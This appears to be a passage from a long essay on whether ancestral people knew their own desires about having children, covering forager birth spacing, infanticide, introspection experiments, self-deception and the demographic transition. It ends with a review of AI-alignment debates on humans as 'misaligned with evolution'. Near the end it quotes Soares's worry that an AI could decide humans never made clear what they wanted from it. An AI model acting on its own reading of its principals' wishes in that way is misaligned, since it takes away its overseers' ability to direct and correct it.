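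Nicholas Blurton Jones, who had studied bird behaviour at Oxford, and his colleague Richard Sibly thought short birth intervals were so harmful among the !Kung because of the weight mothers had to carry. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones describe the pair's model in *Hunter-gatherer studies and human evolution*. The anthropologist Richard Lee had reported that foraging mothers carried their children everywhere until the age of four, and had calculated how much weight a mother would carry at different birth intervals. Blurton Jones and Sibly added the weight of the food she had to bring home. Their model predicted that four-year intervals would leave her with the most surviving children. In 1986 Blurton Jones checked the prediction against !Kung birth histories and found that children died much more often when births came close together, often enough to make about four years the best interval.

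Later research makes this result look unusual. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado did a similar analysis for the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. As Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell report in *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, short intervals between births did raise child mortality among the Ache, but the effect was "much too weak" to justify the intervals Ache women left. They would have raised more children by having them faster. The !Kung may also have been a poor population to test. Henry Harpending suggested that their numbers had stopped growing because of sexually transmitted infections, which became much more common when more herders arrived in the 1950s. If he is right, disease could explain part of the low !Kung birth rate of 4.7 children per woman, compared with 8.3 among the Ache.

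*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reviews the wider evidence, mostly from small-scale farmers and historical villages. Women who had more births usually lost a larger share of their children. Even so, in every study except one, the women with the most births also had the most surviving children.

*The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) has the largest data set, about 164,000 births in 27 African countries. On average, 5.9 children lived to the age of five for every one who died, and each additional birth to the same mother cut a child's odds of surviving by 14%. Even with that large reduction, small families don't maximise the number of surviving children. If children in a family of four have the average odds, and each further birth cuts every child's odds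 by 14%, then four births leave roughly 3.4 survivors, eight leave 6.1, and the number keeps rising until about the fifteenth birth. National birth rates in the region were well below that, at 3.3 to 7.3 children per woman. Lawson and colleagues conclude that having children must have other drawbacks that they didn't measure.

There are good reasons to be careful with such calculations. Healthier and richer women can have more children and also look after them better, which hides some of the cost of a large family. Relatives also help the mothers who are struggling most, which hides more of it. If women avoid the most dangerous intervals, researchers will rarely see the effects of those intervals. There may also be no single best interval. Haig (2014), in *Interbirth intervals*, argues that an infant's genes generally favour a longer wait before the next birth than its mother's genes do.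 This follows from Hamilton's rule, since the mother is equally related to both children, while the infant is more closely related to itself than to a future sibling.

Even a perfect match between observed and ideal intervals wouldn't show that !Kung women were trying to maximize their surviving children, because much of the spacing happens without any decision. Frequent breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, and a woman who is underfed or overworked is less likely to conceive. When women did explain why they waited, they gave practical reasons. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, quotes a !Kung saying that a woman who has one baby after another "like an animal" has a permanent backache. Ache women recalled advice that another baby would leave too little milk for the older child. Both reasons would have helped a woman space her births sensibly, but neither is about how many descendants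 she would have. There is no reason to think the women were wrong about their own reasons.

### Mothers who gave up their babies

In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2001) argues that even infanticide and abandonment aren't strong evidence against a woman's claim that she wants children. She says that mothers in all societies have killed or abandoned some newborns when they had little help and no other reliable birth control. Other mammals do it too. In one population of wild prairie dogs, mothers abandoned about 10% of litters at birth, and the mothers that did so tended to be underweight.

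Suppose a forager gives birth while her two-year-old is still nursing. If she keeps both children, each has a 40% chance of living to adulthood. If she gives up the newborn, the older child's chance rises to 90%. She can expect to raise 0.8 children by keeping both and 0.9 by keeping one, and she can have another baby when conditions improve. The numbers are invented, but they show how a mother can increase her fitness by letting a baby die. She doesn't have to think in these terms, and she may be heartbroken.

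Historians have used 18th-century Paris as a test case for whether mothers naturally love their children. According to police figures that Hrdy cites, women other than the mother nursed about 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born there in 1780. Most of these babies went to wet nurses in the countryside, and many died. Some historians concluded that the mothers didn't care. Hrdy points out that most of them belonged to working families who needed the wife's labour, and that a baby's chance of survival depended closely on how much the parents could pay. During much of this period, a baby abandoned at birth had a 10–20% chance of surviving. Paying a nurse for the full first year raised the chance to about 60%, and a live-in nurse raised it to 80%, the same as if the mother had breastfed. Parents who wanted to get rid of their babies would hardly have paid for this. Sending babies away also did little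 to limit family size. Without breastfeeding to delay the next pregnancy, wives of butchers and silk-makers in Lyon gave birth almost every year and often had 12 to 16 children.

An experiment at a Paris charity hospital suggests that mothers who gave up their babies could be poor judges of what they would come to feel. In 1831, 24% of women who gave birth there abandoned their babies at the nearby foundling home. Reformers then made one group of poor mothers stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and the share who abandoned them fell to 10%. The reformers' methods were coercive, and no one knows what happened to these families later. But if the groups were otherwise similar, over half of the mothers who would have abandoned their babies decided to keep them after eight days together.

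Hrdy explains this by suggesting that two systems guide a mother. One weighs money, custom and the future, and the other responds to the touch and smell of the child. A pregnant woman who said she couldn't keep her baby may have described the first system accurately and had no way to describe the second, because the baby hadn't set it off yet. The forager is in a better position to describe it than the women in Paris, because she has probably nursed a child or watched her sister nurse one. If she says she wants children, abandoning one doesn't prove her wrong, but it would if she said she would raise any child she had, whatever the circumstances.

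### What did men get from status?

Men often say they want respect, and respect seems to have helped them leave more descendants. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They counted strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as forms of status, and compared them with men's success at finding wives, having children and keeping those children alive. The average correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

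A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for only about 4% (0.19 squared) of the differences between men, but selection can turn a small advantage into a strong desire over thousands of generations. The correlation was 0.18 among both foragers and farmers who used ploughs, which suggests that it didn't depend on the large fortunes that came with agriculture. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, a study of 90 populations, similarly found that inequality in how many children people have doesn't vary strongly with how a society gets its food.

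These results show that status was a proxy for fitness. They don't show that men sought status because they wanted children, or that a man who said he simply liked being admired was mistaken. They do raise doubts about the more flattering explanation that a man sought influence for the sake of his children's welfare. Status did more to help men find partners and father children than to keep their children alive, so a man who gave that explanation may have been leaving something out.

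Hunting provides a more direct test, because men do say why they hunt. Hadza interviewed by Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues ranked feeding the family among their main motives for foraging. The Ache, however, got about three-quarters of their calories from food acquired by people outside their household. Ache men concentrated on large game, and their wives and children received no special share of it. Hawkes and colleagues think a man could often gain more by showing off with a big kill than by feeding his family. If a man hunts to show off but says he hunts to feed his family, his report is inaccurate, though it may be sincere.

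Other researchers on the same Ache project never accepted this interpretation. A man who shares meat today may receive some when his own hunt fails, so sharing could also feed his children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite a study in which Hadza men with newborns brought home more of the foods that people share less widely, as we would expect if they cared about their families. Hunters probably had both motives but overstated the role of family when they explained why they hunted.

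### People who chose small families or none

Spacing and abandonment can both increase the number of children who survive. Choosing to have no children is a clearer exception, and people made this choice long before modern contraception.

The Greek historian Polybius complained in the 2nd century BC that the cities of Greece were emptying although they had suffered no continuous wars or epidemics. He blamed greed and laziness. Men no longer wanted to marry, he wrote, or if they did, they raised only one or two of their children, to bring them up in luxury and leave them rich. Polybius was a moralist and had no birth statistics, but his complaint is specific, and the motive he describes is the one Hesiod had recommended five centuries earlier.

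Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite mathematical models in which leaving a larger estate to fewer heirs produces more descendants in the long run. But they find that parents in societies with inherited wealth typically had many children instead and favoured some of them, for example by leaving the whole farm to the eldest son. Polybius's Greeks had this option too. If he described them correctly, they wanted a comfortable, wealthy household more than they wanted a large number of descendants.

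The emperor Augustus's marriage laws show that he thought many upper-class Romans were avoiding parenthood too. The laws, passed in 18 BC and AD 9, limited what unmarried and childless people could inherit, and gave privileges to parents of three children. The historian Cassius Dio notes that the two consuls who gave their names to the second law were unmarried and childless. We can't tell from the laws how many Romans were avoiding parenthood, because some childless couples wanted children but couldn't have them, and others had lost all the children they had.

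Historians disagree about whether ordinary people could have limited their families if they had wanted to. In *Contraception and Abortion from the Ancient World to the Renaissance* (1992), John Riddle argues that ancient women had effective herbal contraceptives and abortion drugs. He relies on recipes from ancient medical writers and on modern laboratory studies, many of them on animals, which found that some of the plants affect fertility. Critics reply that an extract's effect in rats doesn't show that a tea of uncertain strength worked in women. In *Natural Fertility and Family Limitation in Roman Marriage* (1994), Bruce Frier used census returns from Roman Egypt to look for the effects such drugs should have had. He found a pattern of natural fertility, in which couples don't limit births according to how many children they already have. Wives went on having children into their forties.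 Some women may still have used the drugs successfully, especially outside marriage, but not on a scale that shows up in the records.

This dispute affects what we can infer from a large family. If Riddle is right, a woman with nine children had a real chance to stop earlier and didn't, so she probably wanted most of them. If Frier is right, which seems more likely for most married women, we can infer little about her wishes from how many children she had. Likewise, the Tsimane women's large families don't contradict their answers.

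Religious celibacy sometimes served fitness, though it looks like an even clearer departure from it. Tibetan families used to send as many as one boy in seven to a monastery for life. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied Tibetan villages in western China and found that men whose brother was a monk were wealthier and had more children. A monk gave up his claim to the family's herds, so his brothers no longer had to compete with him for them. His parents ended up with more grandchildren. Since parents usually made the decision while the boy was young, the practice is better evidence of their interests than of what he wanted.

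That explanation doesn't work for Melania the Younger, a Roman heiress born around AD 383. According to her ancient biographer, she wanted a celibate marriage, but her husband insisted on first having two children to inherit their property. Both children died young. The couple then took a vow of celibacy, sold estates across the empire and gave most of the money to the poor and the Church. Melania's relatives gained nothing from her celibacy, and some of them tried to stop her giving the money away. Her biographer was writing about a saint and presumably polished the story, but the main events of her life are well attested. If someone had asked her what she wanted most, she would have said God, and her conduct would have been consistent with that answer.

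Few people lived like Melania, but many admired those who did. Christians and Buddhists both built large institutions around the idea that the best life was one without children. A motive strong enough to build such institutions must have been part of human nature long before the contraceptive pill.

### Do people know their own motives?

A woman who says she eats honey because it is sweet is right about her motive, even if she doesn't know why people evolved to like sweet things. Similarly, our forager's ignorance of natural selection doesn't make her wrong about wanting children.

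People who want children for the status that parenthood brings, but believe they want them for another reason, are wrong about the desire itself. Psychologists have good evidence that people make roughly this kind of mistake.

The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers said no.

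In another experiment, students judged a job applicant from her file. The researchers varied what the file said, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The students then said how much each fact had influenced them. Except for their judgements of her intelligence, their answers had little to do with the facts' real effects. But the answers closely matched the guesses of other people, who had never seen the file and were only asked how such facts would influence someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when we explain our own judgements, we often use the same common-sense theories a stranger would use, instead of looking inward.

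If the forager explains herself this way, she will give the explanation her neighbours would find plausible. In a society where everyone thinks women have children out of love, she will say she had hers out of love, whether or not love fully explains it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks question the stockings study in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They suggest that shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have had no direct influence on the shoppers, and they would have been right to deny it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their thinking quite accurately if they do it while solving a problem instead of explaining themselves afterwards.

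Nisbett and Wilson also claimed less than people often think. They thought we are bad at reporting the processes that lead to our judgements, but they accepted that we know more than observers do about our own feelings, evaluations and plans. Someone who says "I want another child because my first is lonely" is reporting a feeling, and perhaps a plan, and adding a theory about the cause. The experiments call only the theory into question.

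*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, suggests that people can lose track even of what they chose. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. But on three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, or at most about a quarter if we include people who later said they had suspected something. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations were as confident and detailed as the ones they gave for their real choices.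 Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

The effect also occurs with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral questions and, after they answered, secretly reversed two of the statements. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

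These experiments are good evidence that a fluent, heartfelt explanation may not describe the real cause of a choice. They are much weaker evidence about strong desires, because the participants had looked at the faces for a few seconds and had no reason to care about them. A mother who reached for her own child and received someone else's would notice immediately. Hrdy reports that within days of giving birth, a woman can pick out her own baby's clothes by smell. People's reports are probably most reliable about the things that matter most to them and that they deal with every day, such as their children.

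### Could people have fooled themselves about wanting children?

Nisbett and Wilson's participants had nothing to gain from their mistakes. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), propose that some errors about ourselves are useful. A liar may look nervous, struggle to keep the story straight, or sound too controlled. Someone who believes the false story gives none of these signs and doesn't have to keep the truth in mind. If others discover that the story is false, they will also forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers therefore argue that selection favoured self-deception because it helped people deceive others. They count ordinary biases as self-deception, such as not looking for unwelcome information or forgetting it.

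If they are right, the thought experiment has a serious problem. We made the forager honest by giving her no motive to lie to the questioner, but she would have formed her view of herself among people she did have a motive to mislead.

The journal published the paper together with several replies. Aldert Vrij questioned whether people needed self-deception to fool others, since most of us are already bad at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) reviewed many experiments and found that people told truth from lies 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers had already argued that these experiments mostly involve strangers who can't ask questions and have little at stake, unlike people who live together for years. Other critics, including Steven Pinker, thought the theory stretched the word "self-deception" too far. A man who overrates himself because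 he never looked for evidence against it is biased, but it's not obvious that any part of him knows the truth and is hiding it.

Later experiments support the central prediction. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), told some participants that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on an intelligence test. These participants became more confident that they really had done well, even when they reported their beliefs privately and were paid for accuracy. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive. In a later study with Egon Tripodi, they tested debaters at international competitions, where organizers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in whichever side they had to argue, and their beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards it. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted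 after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments.

These studies show that people come to believe what they benefit from saying. They don't show that anyone can do this for a desire as basic as wanting children, or that the tendency evolved to help people deceive others. Still, the theory suggests that people are least accurate about motives that would make them seem worse partners or neighbours if they admitted them. A Hadza man who said he shared meat because he had a good heart may have been right, but he would have believed the same thing if he shared it to impress women. People probably had less reason to disguise a desire for children, though a young wife whose in-laws expected a large family might have talked herself into wanting one.

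### Which answers would have been accurate?

The accuracy of the reports would have varied across the five interview questions. Most people would have had no answer to the question about copies of genes, so there would have been no report to assess. If someone had explained the question to the forager and she had said no, she would have been right. Women said they spaced their births because of the strain on their backs and their milk supply, and Melania's celibacy is hard to explain if she was secretly trying to increase the number of her relatives.

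A woman who said she didn't want as many descendants as possible was probably right too. A large family is poor evidence against her if she had no reliable way to prevent it, and people who found ways to have small families acted as she would have predicted. The answer "as many as God sends" was accurate if it meant she had no plan. A chief who said he wanted as many sons as he could get, and who kept marrying younger wives to have them, might also have been accurate, at least until having more sons meant losing the wives or standing he valued more.

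The most trustworthy answer is the yes to wanting children and grandchildren. It reports a strong, familiar desire, which is the kind of thing people know about themselves, and it fits how mothers behaved even in the cases that seem to count most against it. But it leaves out the conditions. A woman who wanted children might not have wanted a baby in a year when she had no husband or sister to help, and she might not have thought to mention that to a stranger who asked only whether she wanted children.

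Her account of what she would give up for them deserves much less trust. She would have been predicting her choices in situations she had mostly never faced, and the mothers in the Paris hospital show how much a week with a baby can change such a choice. What people said they wanted most from life falls in between. They did want the food, love and company they listed, but they would have been less reliable about the order, and even less reliable about their reasons, because they had every incentive to emphasize generosity over vanity.

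A skilled psychologist who sat in on the forager's interview could have corrected her on several points, especially why she did things and what she would do under pressure, but would have had no grounds to correct her when she said she wanted children.

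## Did contraception and wealth change what people valued, or only what they could do?

If the forager was right that she wanted children, we still need to explain why people with much the same nature now have so few. The change came with an enormous increase in what people could do. Over about two centuries, people in most of the world grew richer, learned how to keep babies alive, and gained reliable ways to avoid having them. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

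### When birth rates fell

French couples began limiting births within marriage in the late 18th century, mainly by withdrawal, about a hundred years before couples in most of Europe. England was richer and industrialized earlier, but its birth rate didn't begin its long fall until the 1870s. By the 1930s, about three decades before the contraceptive pill went on sale, several European countries had birth rates too low to replace their populations. In most of Asia and Latin America the fall began in the 1960s or later, and it is still at an early stage in parts of Africa.

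The later declines were often much faster. Thailand's birth rate halved in 12 years, from 4.3 children per woman in 1975 to 2.2 in 1987, while Britain's took about fifty years. But Pritchett (1994) points out in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* that almost everything else in Thailand changed quickly too. Infant mortality fell by 60% in 25 years, income per person tripled in 30, and the share of adult women with no schooling dropped from 60% to 20%. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell which made families smaller.

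The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about five in the early 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea was at about 0.7, while sub-Saharan Africa still averaged above four.

Better child survival explains part of the fall in births. A couple who want four children to grow up need six births if a third of children die, and barely more than four if almost none do. But most couples in rich countries now stop well before four.

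There are three main explanations for the rest. People may have wanted small families all along and then got the means to have them. They may have come to want fewer children. Or they may have wanted the same things as their ancestors, but found that a small family now served those wants better. These explanations have different implications for what an ancestor would have said about herself.

### Did people finally get the families they wanted?

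The Tsimane fit this explanation well, since the women wanted between four and five children on average and were on course to have nine. If most of the world had been like them, women in countries with high birth rates would have had far more children than they wanted.

Pritchett found that this gap was mostly small in surveys from developing countries. Women in Cameroon in 1978 were having an average of 6.4 children and wanted 6.1, while women in Sri Lanka in 1987 were having 2.6 and wanted 2.2. Across all the surveys, differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in how many they had. Pritchett concluded that family planning programmes explain at most 5% of the variation between countries.

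The 90% figure is probably too high. To calculate how many children women wanted, demographers took the actual birth rate and removed any birth that took a woman past the number she had named. The wanted and actual rates are bound to be similar because they count many of the same births. When Pritchett instead used the average number of children that women called ideal, which doesn't have this problem, the share fell to about 65%. He attributed the drop to errors in measuring ideals.

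He also considered that mothers might raise their stated ideal to match the number of children they already have, as Tsimane mothers seem to have done. To avoid this problem, he looked at whether women with two, four or six living children said they wanted any more. A woman can answer this without calling any of her existing children unwanted. Actual births still rose by about 0.9 for each extra child that women wanted.

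His most useful evidence for the thought experiment comes from 17 countries with complete surveys from two dates, seven to twelve years apart. Birth rates in these countries fell by an average of 1.08 children per woman, and the number of children women wanted fell by 1.32. The gap between wanted and actual births widened in 11 of the 17 countries, though it should have narrowed if contraception had been letting women act on an existing wish for small families.

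Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed that social and economic changes are major causes of falling birth rates, but rejected Pritchett's conclusion that family planning programmes have little effect. Pritchett's own figures give them some support. If the number of children women wanted fell faster than the number they had, many women were having more children than they wanted, and better contraception could have helped them. Isabel Günther and Kenneth Harttgen later repeated Pritchett's analysis. They mostly confirmed it, according to *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, an article by C-Fam, an advocacy group sympathetic to Pritchett's view. The article says they also found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than women elsewhere to have the smaller families they wanted.

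The best evidence that access matters comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. In October 1977 a research centre began providing half of the area's villages with an unusually intensive family planning service. Every two weeks, a project worker visited each married woman who could become pregnant and offered free pills, condoms, injections and intrauterine devices. The workers were mostly well-educated married women from influential local families, and they used contraception themselves. The other villages had only the usual government services. The centre didn't choose the villages at random, but both halves were poor, mostly Muslim, and next to each other.

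Within 18 months, contraceptive use in the first group of villages rose from 7% to 33%. By 1980 the birth rate there was 5.1 children per woman, compared with 6.7 in the other villages. The gap of about 1.6 births lasted into the 1990s. Pritchett accepts the result but says few governments could afford to repeat it. He estimates that a 35-year-old woman in the project had received over 300 visits by the early 1990s, and that preventing one birth cost more than Bangladesh's annual income per person.

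The cost of the Matlab programme doesn't affect the thought experiment. It is about as close as researchers have come to giving a pre-modern population contraceptives without changing the rest of life. Births fell by a quarter, so some women had been having children sooner or more often than they wanted, but women still had about five children each. More than half of the increase in contraceptive use came from women who wanted another child later, and only about an eighth came from women who wanted no more. The contraceptives may not explain the whole fall of 1.6 births per woman, because fortnightly visits from a respected neighbour could also change how many children a woman wants.

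To the extent that this explanation is right, an ancestor who said she wanted as many children as possible was already wrong about what she wanted, because she would have stopped at four or five if she had had the choice. An ancestor who said she wanted four or five was right at the time, and her answer would have predicted her behaviour after she got the pill. The evidence from Matlab suggests, though, that contraception alone would not have reduced her family to two children.

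### Did people come to want fewer children?

Pritchett's surveys show that the number of children women wanted fell. This could happen without any change in what they valued.

Suppose a woman values her first child at 10 points, her second at 7, and the next four at 5, 4, 3 and 2. In her village, the burden of raising each child is 2.5 points in food, work and worry, after subtracting the help that children give. She wants five children, because the fifth is worth more than 2.5 points and the sixth is worth less. Then she moves to a city, where a child needs years of schooling and she has to give up wages to look after it. The burden rises to 6 points per child, so she now wants two, though her values haven't changed.

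Suppose instead that she stays in the village, where costs don't change, but comes to care less about having a large family, so that a third child is worth only 2 points to her. She again wants two. In both cases she would tell an interviewer that she wanted five children and later that she wanted two, so the interviewer couldn't tell whether her values had changed or only her circumstances.

Pritchett's own interpretation is closer to the city case. He thinks parents respond to social, economic and cultural conditions, and that birth rates fall when those conditions make children less attractive. France doesn't fit a purely economic version of this view well, because the English were richer and moved to cities earlier but kept having large families for another century. Historians have suggested that the Catholic Church lost its influence over French couples unusually early, which sounds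 more like a change in values.

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviews several theories of how such a change could spread. One is that people copy successful people. Someone who puts off having children to study or build a career is more likely to reach a prominent position, and people who admire her may copy her small family along with her other habits. Another theory, which Colleran credits to Lesley Newson and colleagues, is that relatives encourage births and that modern life weakens their influence. A forager lives among people who share her genes and benefit, in Hamilton's sense, when she has children. *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility* points out that cheap transport let people move far from their families for work, so most of their daily contact is now with people who aren't related to them.

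These theories help explain why peoples with very different religions and economies have all moved towards having about two children per family. But researchers have published only a modest number of models. Social influence is also hard to separate from economic change, because the schools and jobs that make children expensive also bring people into contact with strangers.

If values did change in this way, an ancestor who said she wanted a big family could have been completely accurate, even though her descendants a few generations later wanted small families. They would have acquired that wish from people she never met.

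### Do smaller families serve the same aims?

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has proposed that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to limit births when more children would get in the way. For most of history these motives served fitness well, because children with more resources were more likely to survive and have families of their own. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, which follows three generations of Finns in the 18th and 19th centuries, reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children people had and how well those children did. In modern economies almost every child survives, but there is hardly any limit to how much education parents can usefully buy. On Kaplan's account, parents with the same motives as before therefore concentrate their money and time on one or two children.

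There is evidence that ordinary families gained from doing this. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* uses adult height as a measure of how well people were fed and cared for as children. In the villages it covers, short parents were more likely to stop having children early, perhaps because they had little money. The children of couples who stopped early were taller on average.

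Small families could even increase fitness in the long run, as they do in the inheritance models that Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite. In that case, modern parents would still be doing what selection favors.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with records of about 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They traced 96% of these people, and all their registered descendants, up to 2009. Parents in the original group had 2.3 children on average, although most had probably finished having children before the pill reached Sweden in the 1960s.

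Growing up in a small family had clear social advantages. People from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, were less likely to enter university, and had lower incomes. The benefits of a small family were greatest when the parents were already well off. These benefits also reached the parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren, though they generally weakened with each generation.

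To measure fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more times each person's living descendants would pass on that person's genes:

F = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + r₃v₃ + …

Each term stands for one living descendant, where r is relatedness, as in Hamilton's rule, and v is the number of further children the descendant can expect, given age, sex and existing family. A granddaughter (r = 1/4) expected to have 1.6 more children adds 0.4 to the total, while a 60-year-old daughter adds nothing, because her contribution now comes through her own children.

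On this measure, small families never caught up. Their descendants weren't more successful at surviving, marrying or having children, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted their long-term fitness. According to the Royal Society's public summary, *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), having a small family reduced the total number of long-term descendants.

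These results come from one rich and peaceful country with a generous welfare state. Some theorists think wealthy families may gain most in rare disasters, when poorer families die out. But according to Colleran, researchers who modelled this found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which families that had few children, and had them late, replaced the others. She found no evidence from any population that having a small family eventually increases fitness.

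Goodman and colleagues conclude that limiting family size makes sense as a way to raise children who can compete socially and economically, but not as a way to maximize fitness. This supports Kaplan's view that parents kept the old aims after those aims stopped serving fitness. His view also explains why the number of children women wanted could fall so quickly when schooling and paid work became common. It doesn't explain as well why some people choose to have no children, since they have no children to invest more in.

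If this explanation is right, an ancestor who said she wanted her children to live and do well reported her values accurately, and parents in Uppsala still share them. A questioner who expected her descendants to have large families would have been wrong only because he assumed that people who want thriving children will keep having many.

### Have humans departed from fitness at all?

All three explanations assume that small families depart from what selection rewarded. Three essays written for an AI alignment audience question that assumption.

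Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that humans are extraordinarily successful by evolution's standard, the number of gene copies. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of over 10,000. There are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees and more than eight billion people. He says that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out, and we don't. He accepts that most individuals fail to maximize their fitness, but thinks this is irrelevant because in many species only a small minority reproduce at all.

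The best reply, from a critic who posts as TekhneMakre, is that selection doesn't favour genes for making a species numerous. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and these can harm the species. Suppose the number of surviving children a woman has is

2 − 0.3p + 0.2c

where p is the share of the population that carries a certain gene, and c is 1 if she carries it and 0 if she doesn't. When the gene is rare, carriers have about 2.2 children and everyone else has two. Carriers always have 0.2 more than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then every woman has 1.9 children and the population is shrinking. Selection favoured the gene at every step, so population size is a poor measure of what selection was favouring.

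*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) continues the argument between TekhneMakre and Cannell. TekhneMakre points out that few men want to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have many more children, and that many couples who could raise a child avoid pregnancy. Cannell answers that some men go to great lengths to donate, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre agrees that these men probably do pursue something like fitness, but says there are very few of them. The size of the human population is also weak evidence of what people want. People developed farming and medicine for many reasons, and having more food and fewer deaths increased the population regardless of those reasons.

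The history of the demographic transition supports TekhneMakre here. Population grew fastest while birth rates were falling, because death rates had fallen sooner. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s and then decline. Some of Cannell's readers reply that groups with large families will replace everyone else, so selection will correct the problem. That may happen if children keep their parents' habits, but so far customs have changed much faster than genes. The forager was speaking about herself and people like her, so a world population of eight billion doesn't make her answer a better guide to how many children her great-granddaughters would have.

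Kaj Sotala has a deeper objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour, where each copy of the gene version for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the version for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the two versions' fitness, and they measure how strongly he favours lightness. It would be odd to say that he was breeding the moths for fitness. He argues that selection in nature likewise acts on particular traits, and that the traits it favours keep changing. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and light ones did better again once the air was cleaner. The academic paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* also treats fitness as a measure of the intensity of selection, under each of the four definitions it discusses.

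Sotala concludes that selection gave humans many desires, including sex, having children, looking after children and making art, rather than a single target they could later abandon. It also gave them a way of weighing these desires that depends on circumstances. Foragers want fewer children than farmers do, because children are a burden to foragers but useful workers on a farm. He treats infanticide as an early way to limit family size. Anthropologists who worked among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Sotala also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, and a 2022 survey in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

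One long reply to the essay accepts many of these facts but disputes the moth example. A breeder can prefer any colour he likes, but birds and soot favoured dark moths because those moths survived and reproduced better. When light moths survived better, selection favoured them instead. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so it is reasonable to call them the target of selection. The reply adds that Soares's argument requires only that old desires have different results now than they had in the ancestral environment, not that a new desire appeared from nowhere.

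Sotala accepted this last point. He agreed with the weak claim that behaviour may drift from its original effect by some unknown amount when circumstances change, and said he had been arguing against the strong claim that it will change beyond recognition. His critic thought the weak claim was enough for the argument.

Sotala is more persuasive about motives than about numbers. Even the !Kung, with their long gaps between births, had far more than one or two children each, so a return to foragers' habits wouldn't make families as small as modern ones. Infanticide is also a poor substitute for contraception, because it comes after nine months of pregnancy and a dangerous birth. But if he is right that people still weigh the same desires in the same way, an ancestor's honest list of everything she cared about would still be accurate today. The list would have helped the questioner only if the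 ancestor could also have explained how she would weigh those desires in a life she had never seen.

Critics and defenders of the evolutionary argument agree on more than they seem to. By the end of the exchange with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made much sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution can't plan and so has no aims for humans to share. Soares concedes this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, but says it isn't reassuring, because an AI could likewise decide that humans were never clear about what they wanted from it.

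In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace argues that selection favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. If humans were selected for existing, they may be doing astonishingly well, since they might one day spread across galaxies. Grace admits that they might also wipe themselves out, but she finds it surprising that urges which evolved for life 200,000 years ago could take a species so far.

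Several readers objected that this changes the subject. Selection can favour individuals who drive their own group to extinction, as long as their share of it keeps growing, so it never rewarded the survival of humanity as such. Another reader asked whether people who replaced their DNA with some other machinery would count as a success. All the selection in human history acted on genes made of DNA, and that history doesn't settle whether what it rewarded should be described as "genes made of DNA" or "genes made of anything".

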